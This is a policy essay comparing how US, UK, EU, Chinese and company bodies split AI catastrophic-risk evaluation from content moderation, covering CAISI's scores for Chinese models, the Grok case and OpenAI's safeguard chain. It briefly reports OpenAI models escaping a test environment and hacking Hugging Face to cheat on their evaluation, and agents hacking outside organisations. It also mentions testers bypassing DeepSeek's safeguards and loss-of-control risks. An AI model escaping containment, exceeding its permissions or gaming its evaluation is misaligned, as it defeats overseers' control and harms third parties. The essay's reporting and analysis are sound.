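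CAISI repeated the exercise with Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI's "CCP alignment score" is the average share of Party talking points that a model agrees with when answering a test question. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic.

If a question about Taiwan has five Party talking points attached and the model's answer agrees with two, the answer scores 40%. The model's overall score is the average across all questions. A model that scores 26% might agree with every talking point on about a quarter of the questions and none on the rest, or with a few of them on every question, so the score does not mean that the model censors a quarter of what it says.

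The result also depends on which questions the testers choose and which statements they count as talking points. The centre expanded both lists between the two evaluations, and warned that Kimi's scores could not be compared with those in the earlier report. Agreeing with talking points is also not quite the same as censorship. Taken literally, the definition would give a low score to a model that refused to discuss a massacre, although most people would call that censorship. A government's talking point may also be true, in which case agreeing with it need not mislead anyone.

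### Does the score belong beside hacking tests?

There is a case for measuring this. American businesses and developers were downloading far more Chinese models, and a company that builds a customer service system on one would want to know if it gives slanted answers. Running the model on the company's own computers would not remove the slant, which appears to be in the model itself. Kimi's scores also show that a model that seems balanced in English can behave quite differently in Chinese, which few American buyers would discover themselves.

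Presenting the political score as a security result like the others is harder to justify. When testers try to hijack an agent, they can check whether it sent the password, and people with opposing views will agree on the answer. For the political score, someone first has to decide which claims about Taiwan or Tibet are misleading. The centre could defend many of those decisions with good historical evidence, but they are still the kind of judgement that Kyle said scientists should not be making for the state.

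The harm also differs in kind. A hijacked agent can do damage immediately, and a more capable one might help to attack a power station, whereas a biased answer about Chinese history misinforms one reader at a time. For Americans who use Kimi in English, the 7% score suggests a fairly small problem. Large-scale propaganda could be much more serious, but agreement with a list of claims is poor evidence that a model can change people's minds. To assess that risk, the centre would need to test for that ability, as the British institute does.

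By the definitions used here, scoring a model's answers is evaluation, not moderation, because the centre did not order anyone to change them. But it is not catastrophic risk evaluation, and it carries some of moderation's political risk. That risk is small for now, because few American politicians will defend Chinese propaganda. But the method would work equally well with another list, so a future administration could ask the same team to score American models for agreement with its opponents' talking points. The centre would struggle to explain why that was outside its remit. The American government already has rules on political bias in the AI it buys.

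Lutnick's comments show how quickly such findings are put to political use. He said the DeepSeek report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Such statements give readers a reason to doubt the hijacking results too, although the evidence for those is much stronger. The centre could have avoided this by leaving the political questions to a university or another part of government with China specialists, and publishing its security tests separately.

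The centre's later work was less convenient for the administration. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the best American ones, but cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. The centre had chosen its tests before seeing the results. The evaluation covered hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and included no political score. This omission may not mean the centre had decided to abandon the subject, because the evaluation also left out the hijacking and safeguard tests.

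### The American centre in 2026

By then the centre was in trouble for other reasons. In April the administration appointed Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, and sources told The Washington Post that he was removed for this reason, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, resigned in July after about three months, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Nobody gave a public reason, according to Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*. The head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

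The centre also stopped publishing. In June the administration reportedly told it to release no more public reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. Some secrecy is reasonable when a test reveals how to attack something, but the evaluation of DeepSeek's newest model consisted mainly of scores and prices, which would hardly help an attacker. Without such reports, outsiders cannot tell how much work the centre is doing or whether that work is careful.

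Other parts of government meanwhile took over important decisions. An executive order in June gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, authority over a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this concentration of power because no outside expert can catch mistakes. The NSA's work is far removed from content moderation, but companies and the public still have little basis for trusting its judgement when they cannot see the threshold, the evidence or a second opinion.

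That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, then lifted the restriction before the end of June. The centre is part of the same department but, according to Сизов, did not have a central role in the dispute. A government that wanted its technical experts to settle such questions would have given them a more prominent role.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried, that by November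 staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

Critics quoted there feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could give it more influence and money. It needs more money, since it gets $10 million a year for a long list of duties. But an informal arrangement offers little protection from interference, because no published rule sets out what the White House may ask of the staff or whether they can refuse.

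The centre has been renamed a second time, for reasons unrelated to its remit, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the whole federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

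### Did a narrower remit protect either institute?

The British institute has attracted little political controversy since the government dropped speech from its work, but it had a fairly quiet time before that too, so its record gives limited support to people who want evaluators to stay away from speech. A Conservative government founded it with a remit that included bias and misinformation, and it kept that remit when Labour took power in 2024. A change of ruling party nearly ended the American institute, whose remit was much narrower. Kyle presented the decision to drop speech as a matter of focus and public expectations, and did not say that it was meant to protect the institute from political opponents.

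The calm in Britain has other possible explanations. Disputes about speech there are directed at Ofcom, the separate regulator that enforces the law on online platforms. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a British test result threatens fewer powerful domestic interests. The institute is also part of a ministry whose leaders, under both parties, have wanted it to succeed. These conditions could change. Kyle announced a new remit in a speech, and a later minister who is less friendly to the institute could do the same.

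The American case is stronger evidence that avoiding speech work is not enough. The centre's predecessor did no speech work and was still accused of censorship. The government then renamed it and gave it an explicit focus on security, but the centre still lost two directors in four months, its right to publish and much of its independence from the White House. The reported reasons were a director's former employer, national security and poor coordination between officials, none of which concerned speech. Fall's departure remains unexplained.

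The remit may still make a difference. Lutnick used the charge of censorship to justify the first renaming, and that charge does not feature in the disputes of 2026. The new name and remit may have removed it, as Ball would have hoped, or the administration may have had no reason to accuse a body it now controlled. A better test will come when another party wins the White House and inherits the centre and its list of Chinese talking points.

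Keeping moderation away from evaluators probably removes one excuse for attacking them, which is worthwhile if the drawbacks are small. In Britain, it meant that nobody clearly took responsibility for testing advanced models for bias. In the United States, a fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would have addressed more of the centre's problems in 2026 than any change to what it was allowed to study.

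## Regulators that hold both jobs: the European Commission and China

The European Commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China both enforce rules on what people may post or generate. They can also order a developer to change its model, whereas the British and American institutes can test models but cannot require changes. The Commission's evaluators got strong powers from a separate law, and its content work has not visibly hindered them, though a 2026 change in the law gave their office much more to do. China's content regulator decides which chatbots the public may use, but its binding tests barely cover catastrophic harm.

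### One department, two laws

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms. It also enforces the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, against companies that make general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. One department, DG CONNECT, does both. The European Commission's page *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* lists enforcing rules on platforms, digital markets and AI among the department's tasks, along with countering disinformation.

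The two laws use "systemic risk" to mean different things. Under the DSA, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, harm to children and damage to elections. In the AI Act, systemic risks come specifically from the abilities of the most capable models and could spread widely. Makers of those models must test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

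Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 75*). The evaluators therefore have no legal independence from the people who police platforms. Article 88 also leaves the Commission free to organise itself, so a future Commission could move the evaluators.

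The two jobs are further apart on the organisation chart. The AI Office is a directorate under Lucilla Sioli, according to the Wikipedia article *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. Online platforms have their own director, Prabhat Agarwal. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *GenAI, design features are key for 2026 DSA enforcement, commission official says* that Agarwal said generative AI would be central to DSA enforcement in 2026. In 2024, the Commission set up separate units for compliance and AI safety inside the AI Office, according to BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*.

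The two reporting lines meet again at Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for both the DSA and the AI Act. A European Commission staff page shows that one adviser in her private office covers both laws and AI safety and enforcement, along with cloud computing and e-commerce. This is the second degree of joining, one agency with separate units, and a few senior people are the most likely to run short of attention.

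The Commission also has few evaluators. After Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm about hacking, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. Most of those in the unit, she said, had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A July 2026 count found 36 people in the unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By either count, the unit is about a twentieth of its department, which had 852 employees in 2025.

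Since 2 August 2026 this small unit has had powers that the British institute lacks. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, evaluate it, restrict its sale and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The DSA allows larger fines, of up to 6%. The two laws also have separate procedures. In July the Commission adopted rules for certain AI Act proceedings (European Commission, 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*).

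### What the omnibus gave the AI Office

The "digital omnibus" on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, is now law. Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the AI Office's new responsibilities took effect on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

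The original Act left most AI products to national authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for two groups. The first is products built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as ChatGPT. The second is AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine, or that qualify as one themselves. National authorities still supervise some sensitive uses, including those by the police, border agencies, banks and courts. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that, for the products it supervises, the AI Office can carry out on-site inspections, accept binding promises from companies and impose fines.

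Little of this new work concerns catastrophic risk. When the Act's rules on high-risk uses start to apply in December 2027, the AI Office will have to check, for example, whether certain hiring tools are fit for use. It also has to enforce a ban, in effect since the start of December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

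The ban brings a kind of content moderation into the AI Office. Officials will enforce a rule on what AI products may generate, though they will not take down individual images. The text defines which body parts count as intimate, excludes cartoonish depictions, and allows changes to the background of an existing intimate picture if they reveal nothing more. A general-purpose image generator complies if its maker has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and ways to report abuse. The two jobs overlap most in filters, so the units may have something to share.

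The AI Office's effort could also drift away from evaluating catastrophic risks. If a national authority suspects that one of these products breaks the law, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will. No such deadline applies to testing a model for weapons risks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool. Meeting deadlines and handling complaints are easy to count, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, easily counted work draws effort away from other work.

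Lawmakers saw that the AI Office would need more people, so the amended Act requires it to have adequate resources, and the preamble calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. But this commitment is subject to the ordinary budget process and includes no figure. It also reserves no staff for the AI safety unit, so the Commission could hire 50 lawyers to deal with image generators and say it had complied. To protect the unit's work, any ring-fenced posts would have to be specifically for evaluators.

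Under the preamble, officials may use information they obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Companies can therefore open their models to testers with less fear of supplying evidence for a DSA fine, which answers one of the main objections to joining the two jobs. But the rule also prevents much of the knowledge sharing that joining them is supposed to bring. Because the rule appears in a recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, a court may eventually have to decide how strict it is.

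### Which risks companies have to test for

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how to assess systemic risk, which the AI Act does not spell out. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show another way of complying with the Act. The main European argument over whether to group harms involving speech and bias with weapons risks took place during the drafting.

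The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination and persuasion together with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that making risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional amounted to rewriting the law. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process because it thought the draft did too little to protect reliable information.

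The argument for the change was that the Act requires a systemic risk to come from the special capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a new one. This is a good argument about hiring software, but it is weaker for a chatbot that millions of people consult, because an identical bias in every answer could spread in the way the definition describes.

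In the final version, every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers

Companies must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The code's examples still include discrimination, along with damage to democratic processes and illegal or false content. A company must consider these, but it makes the first judgement about whether its own product poses a systemic risk, and it needs to carry out the full assessment only if it concludes that it does.

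The compulsory list therefore covers harm to democracy under manipulation. This was a sensible limit, because the code does not ask anyone to decide which political claims are true. It also kept the AI safety unit's core list short, which matters for a team of about 40 people.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. By signing, it promised to assess Grok's models for weapons risks and to consider illegal content. Some months later, Grok caused the largest scandal yet over AI-made images.

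### Grok under both laws

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many used it to undress women and children in them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

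The Commission opened an investigation of X under the DSA on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether X should have sent a special risk report beforehand (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also widened an older case to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for choosing which posts people see (PPC Land, *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*).

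Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok. One report called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a low risk. Much of the dispute is over scope. The DSA covers a platform and its "related systems", and X treated Grok, a chatbot inside its own product, as if it were neither, while Vergnolle argues that it was one or the other. If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle, platforms will find it harder to leave a built-in model out of their reports.

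The AI Act was of little immediate use. Its rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, and the ban on undressing tools did not exist yet. The older content law let the department act within weeks. That is an advantage of having one department enforce both laws, though a separate platform regulator enforcing the content law could have opened the same case.

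A similar case today would involve both teams. The AI Office alone would enforce the AI Act against Grok, on either of its two new grounds, because Grok is part of X and both belong to the same corporate group. The new regulation makes X's DSA risk reports the "first point of entry" for assessing the chatbot. DSA officials may then ask the AI Office for an opinion, and the AI Office can still open its own case. The two teams must coordinate any fines so that X does not pay twice for the same conduct.

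This order works better for images than for weapons. Platform staff know how material spreads on X and can see whether the company responds to reports. But a platform's risk report is an odd place to start assessing whether Grok could help someone make a pathogen, particularly when X left the chatbot out of its reports. The DSA investigation, as the Commission described it, does not cover weapons. To examine that risk, the AI safety unit has to use its separate powers over the underlying model.

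According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. This would interest both of the Commission's teams, because a company with so few safety staff is probably weak at both jobs. If DSA officials had obtained those documents in their investigation, they could pass them on for use in an AI Act case only with the company's consent. In practice, the evaluators would have to ask for them again.

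The Commission has not decided the Grok case after more than ten months. Vergnolle asks what anyone can expect on harder questions, such as disinformation, if the Commission cannot act firmly on child abuse images, which are clearly illegal. The delay is not unusual, since the Commission took two years to reach its first fine against X. It would be much more worrying if the case concerned a model that could help with an attack, although the AI Act lets the Commission restrict such a model.

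More products are coming under the same double supervision. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, with extra duties from January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will have to examine how the underlying model affects elections, public security and mental health, and that outside researchers will gain a right to request data. A content law may therefore let outsiders examine parts of a leading model that the AI Act leaves to the company and the Commission to examine. It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers, because the Commission has not designated the chat function separately, and people often use it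 without searching the web.

### American pressure

European content rules have angered the United States more than any other part of this work. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. Later that month the State Department imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, and four European and British campaigners. The American trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies.

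*EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's attempt to have a European court annul the fine. Regulators had fined X partly because its blue checkmarks could mislead users about who was behind an account, not because it left posts up. A content regulator can apparently provoke a fight over censorship even when its complaint is about deceptive design.

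The Commission has continued to enforce the DSA. In July it approved X's plan for complying with the law (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). On 3 December it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from fraudulent advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The pressure may still have slowed or softened decisions in ways outsiders cannot see.

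There is no clear sign that the dispute has affected enforcement on dangerous capabilities. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model makers, says the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, and asked the makers of the most capable models extra questions. The omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk products but not the rules on these models.

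The AI Office also had an early emergency. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed.

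Asking such questions is easy, and the Commission has announced no fine or restriction under the rules for these models. Uuk describes an open letter in which several research groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further if necessary and to build the capacity to check what companies report about themselves. Four months is too short to tell whether officials are being cautious because of Washington or because the law is new. Euronews raised a purely legal doubt about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, before its maker has put it on sale.

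Moving the evaluators to a separate agency would do little about American retaliation. When critics attacked CISA, they could cut its budget. Foreign governments cannot cut the AI Office's budget, so they threaten the whole EU with trade measures and visa bans, which would do just as much harm if the evaluators had their own agency. The AI Act also falls mainly on American companies, so it would attract pressure even without the DSA. Separation might make it slightly harder for negotiators to trade one law against the other, but the same commissioners would still be involved in the negotiations.

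### China's content regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China controls what people may say online. It is both a government regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission. In July 2023 it issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* with six other government bodies. These rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before it opens to the public. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

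*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, explains what companies have to check and lists 31 risks in an appendix. It came from TC260, a standards committee that works under the Cyberspace Administration's direction. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

| Group of risks in the 2024 document | Number | Examples |
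|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Reputation, portrait, privacy, physical and mental health |
| Unsuitable for certain sensitive uses | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers |

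Seventeen of the 31 risks, those in the groups on socialist values and discrimination, concern content in the narrow sense. All 31 do in the broad sense, because the appendix covers risks in training data and generated text or images. None refers to catastrophic harm as this field understands it. The nearest is the promotion of terrorism, but a model can refuse to praise terrorists and still explain how to make a nerve agent. The risk of inaccurate answers applies to uses such as medical advice and critical infrastructure, where a mistake could be grave, but the concern is reliability rather than helping an attacker.

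Companies test their models against the list using a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. They draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The 5% limit is a sensible protection against overblocking, and some Western companies could learn from it. The procedure probably helps explain why Chinese models repeat Party positions, a tendency the American centre has tried to score.

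Passing this test is weak evidence that a model would refuse to help an attacker. American testers, for example, easily bypassed the safeguards of DeepSeek's most secure model. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Chinese rules apply to a public service with all its filters, while anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. But that is also a weakness of the Chinese system, which controls what a service shows the Chinese public even though a downloaded model can be used anywhere.

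### How weapons and loss of control entered the Chinese rules

Under the general provisions of the 2024 requirements, companies were supposed to pay attention to catastrophic risks: AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But the document set no test or pass mark for these risks. A company whose model gave dangerous answers about pathogens could therefore still pass, unless an official found another reason to fail it, even though answers about separatism could cause a company to fail.

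In September 2024 TC260 published a broader document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It covered the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons and, under ethical risks, the possibility that a future AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A second version in September 2025 warned that models learn some weapons knowledge in training and can retrieve more, so extremists might gain abilities they previously lacked. It also made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

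Both versions are guidance and lack the force of the registration rules. The change in emphasis still matters because such documents often lead to binding standards in China. The national legislature then amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, to call for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The amendment gives regulators a firmer basis for requiring new tests but does not specify which ones.

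Most of the known testing for catastrophic risk happens outside the Cyberspace Administration. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published an assessment of leading models with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It covered areas including biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, persuasion, deception and self-replication, and found that no model had crossed the most serious thresholds. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, also runs AI safety tests. Both research bodies belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that China presented in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI testing institutes.

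China therefore combines the two jobs less in practice than in its rules. Bodies under the Cyberspace Administration, the content regulator, write about both kinds of risk, but researchers elsewhere test models for weapons risks. Those researchers have the expertise but cannot stop a release, while the Cyberspace Administration can stop one but checks mostly for content problems.

### Which arrangement serves each job better?

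The Commission's moderation is much more legitimate than China's. Platforms and users can see its reasons and challenge them in court, as X is doing. A Chinese user whose question about Tiananmen goes unanswered cannot contest the rule or vote out the people who made it. The gap is smaller for evaluation, because neither regulator publishes much about how it judges dangerous capabilities. But in China a censor also writes the rules on weapons risks, so foreigners have reason to suspect that "AI security" means political control, even where the concern about pathogens is genuine.

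Neither regulator has enough expertise in catastrophic risk. The Commission has about 40 people, who seem from Virkkunen's description to be stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The European AI Office is organising a workshop on embedded evaluations of the most capable models. China's specialists are mainly in research institutes, which can recruit scientists who would not want to work for a censor. That is a reason to keep at least the testing separate.

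The two regulators face different political pressures. A foreign government objects to the Commission's content rules. The Cyberspace Administration's officials answer to leaders who would regard an embarrassing chatbot answer about the Party as a serious failure, though they have no opposition party or hostile press to fear. A company seeking registration also has an incentive to prevent such answers and will spend its safety budget accordingly. In China, disputes over speech cannot easily lead to cuts in the evaluators' funding, but the priority given to controlling speech can keep their work from becoming compulsory.

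The apparent crowding out in China began with the rules, not with a shift of staff. Chinese regulators designed the system for public opinion in 2023, when few governments were testing models for catastrophic risks, so there was little testing effort to divert. Europe shows even less sign of diversion so far. Its evaluators had almost no enforcement work until August 2026, and they sent their first requests within weeks. Diversion is more likely later, as the AI Office takes on image generators, hiring tools and national authorities with four-month deadlines.

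Content work may also have helped. China already requires every chatbot to pass a test before it reaches the public, and the Cyberspace Administration could add questions about pathogens to that test with far less effort than building a licensing system from nothing. Few governments have anything comparable. But the test exists to control what the public sees. The 2023 rules exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the public, so a model could escape its developers' control, as OpenAI's did in July, without the regulator ever having tested it.

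The European evaluators have benefited only modestly from the Commission's content work. The AI safety unit's strength comes from the AI Act, which lets it demand a model, test it and keep it off the market, and lawmakers could have given the same powers to a body with no role in content moderation. DG CONNECT was already responsible for AI policy before the DSA existed. Content work did give the department experience of investigating large American companies, and the new designation of ChatGPT may bring in useful data, but a separate agency could have obtained some of these benefits by hiring people from the platform team.

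## How AI companies divide the work

The European Commission supervises AI products but doesn't run them, so it can assign image generators to one team and weapons risks to another. A company that runs a chatbot has to do both jobs on the same product, sometimes on the same conversation. Its evaluators can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Once the model is on sale, stopping someone from using it that way depends largely on the trust and safety team, who write usage rules, look for violations and act against accounts.

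### From a written rule to a banned account

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, shows where catastrophic risk evaluation and content moderation meet. For each risk, staff write a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and how an AI could help them, and then set a threshold. For example, an AI model reaches the "High" level if it meaningfully helps a novice with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may release such a model only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

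The framework allows a company to argue in three ways that its safeguards limit misuse. The company can show that the model reliably refuses to help, that software and staff will catch a misuser before the harm grows too large, or that only trustworthy people have access. The last two arguments rely mostly on work that online platforms were doing long before chatbots existed.

| Step | What staff do | Ordinary trust and safety work? |
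|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Work out who might misuse the model and how | No, this takes biologists and security specialists |
| Written policy | Separate forbidden requests from legitimate research | Partly, since someone has to know which biology is dangerous |
| Training | Teach the model to refuse | No, this is machine learning, though it follows the policy |
| Classifier | Build a second model that reads requests and answers, blocks some and passes others to people | Mostly |
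| Human review | Read the flagged conversation in context | Yes, with a biologist for hard cases |
| Account ban | Close the account, keep the person from returning and hear appeals | Yes |
| Police referral | Report an imminent threat | Yes |
| Threat report | Investigate groups of accounts and publish the findings | Yes, with some intelligence work |

The middle of this chain handles far more cases than biologists could read. Suppose people hold a million conversations about biology with a chatbot each day, and ten of them are malicious. A classifier that catches all ten but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones sends about 5,010 conversations to reviewers, and only about one in 500 of those is a real threat. The company would need about 50 reviewers, each reading 100 conversations a day. If these reviewers are trained generalists who can dismiss nine in ten, about 500 conversations remain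 for people who know virology, enough to occupy ten specialists reading 50 a day each. These numbers are made up, but screening for any rare threat similarly produces mostly false alarms.

OpenAI proposes to judge this part of the chain by how many harmful requests the filters catch, how many of their alarms are correct, how quickly reviewers act and how quickly staff fix known weaknesses. These are measures of content moderation, but OpenAI would use them to help judge catastrophic risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lists "account moderation" and user verification among its safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks. A company that halved its review staff would therefore weaken the case for a release that its evaluators had already supported, even if the model and its test scores had not changed.

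In the last step, OpenAI's investigators publish reports on people who misuse its models. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists one from 8 October 2026 on "false front" operations. The page also lists a community safety report, new protections for teenagers, an update to the rules on how models should behave, and a tool for stopping AI workloads. Readers of that page see all of this as one subject, though quite different people do the work.

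### A capability test with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

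The participants had five tasks, from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The trial measured what the models could do without safety classifiers, rather than what a company's safeguards would allow.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also completed 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked across the tasks. Both groups nonetheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

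Only nine people finished the core tasks, which is too few to settle the question. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis designed afterwards that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, and Anthropic already treats its own as past the lower threshold for biological weapons.

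Tests on a computer gave different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, though on one set of long written virology questions, AI users did no better than the others. An evaluator who relied on computer tests alone could easily overestimate the danger from beginners, because they also have to keep cells alive. The laboratory trial provides better evidence, but about models that companies had replaced by the time the results were available. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the trial's eight weeks were over, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session.

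OpenAI's framework has two kinds of test. Every model it covers goes through automated tests, which are quick to repeat. If the company's safety advisers need more evidence, they can request "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies. OpenAI says it relies on tests that scale partly because it releases models more often. This is practical, but it means that the pace of releases partly determines how the company measures a catastrophic risk.

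### Which skills the jobs share

Hong and colleagues needed an ethics board's approval, laboratory safety training, assessors who did not know which group a sample came from, and advisers in virology, biosecurity and national security. They registered their main question before the study began and their statistical plan before they knew who had used AI. Moderators need almost none of this. They have to read a conversation quickly, recognise slang or a joke, reach the same decision as their colleagues would, and explain it to a customer who is angry about losing an account.

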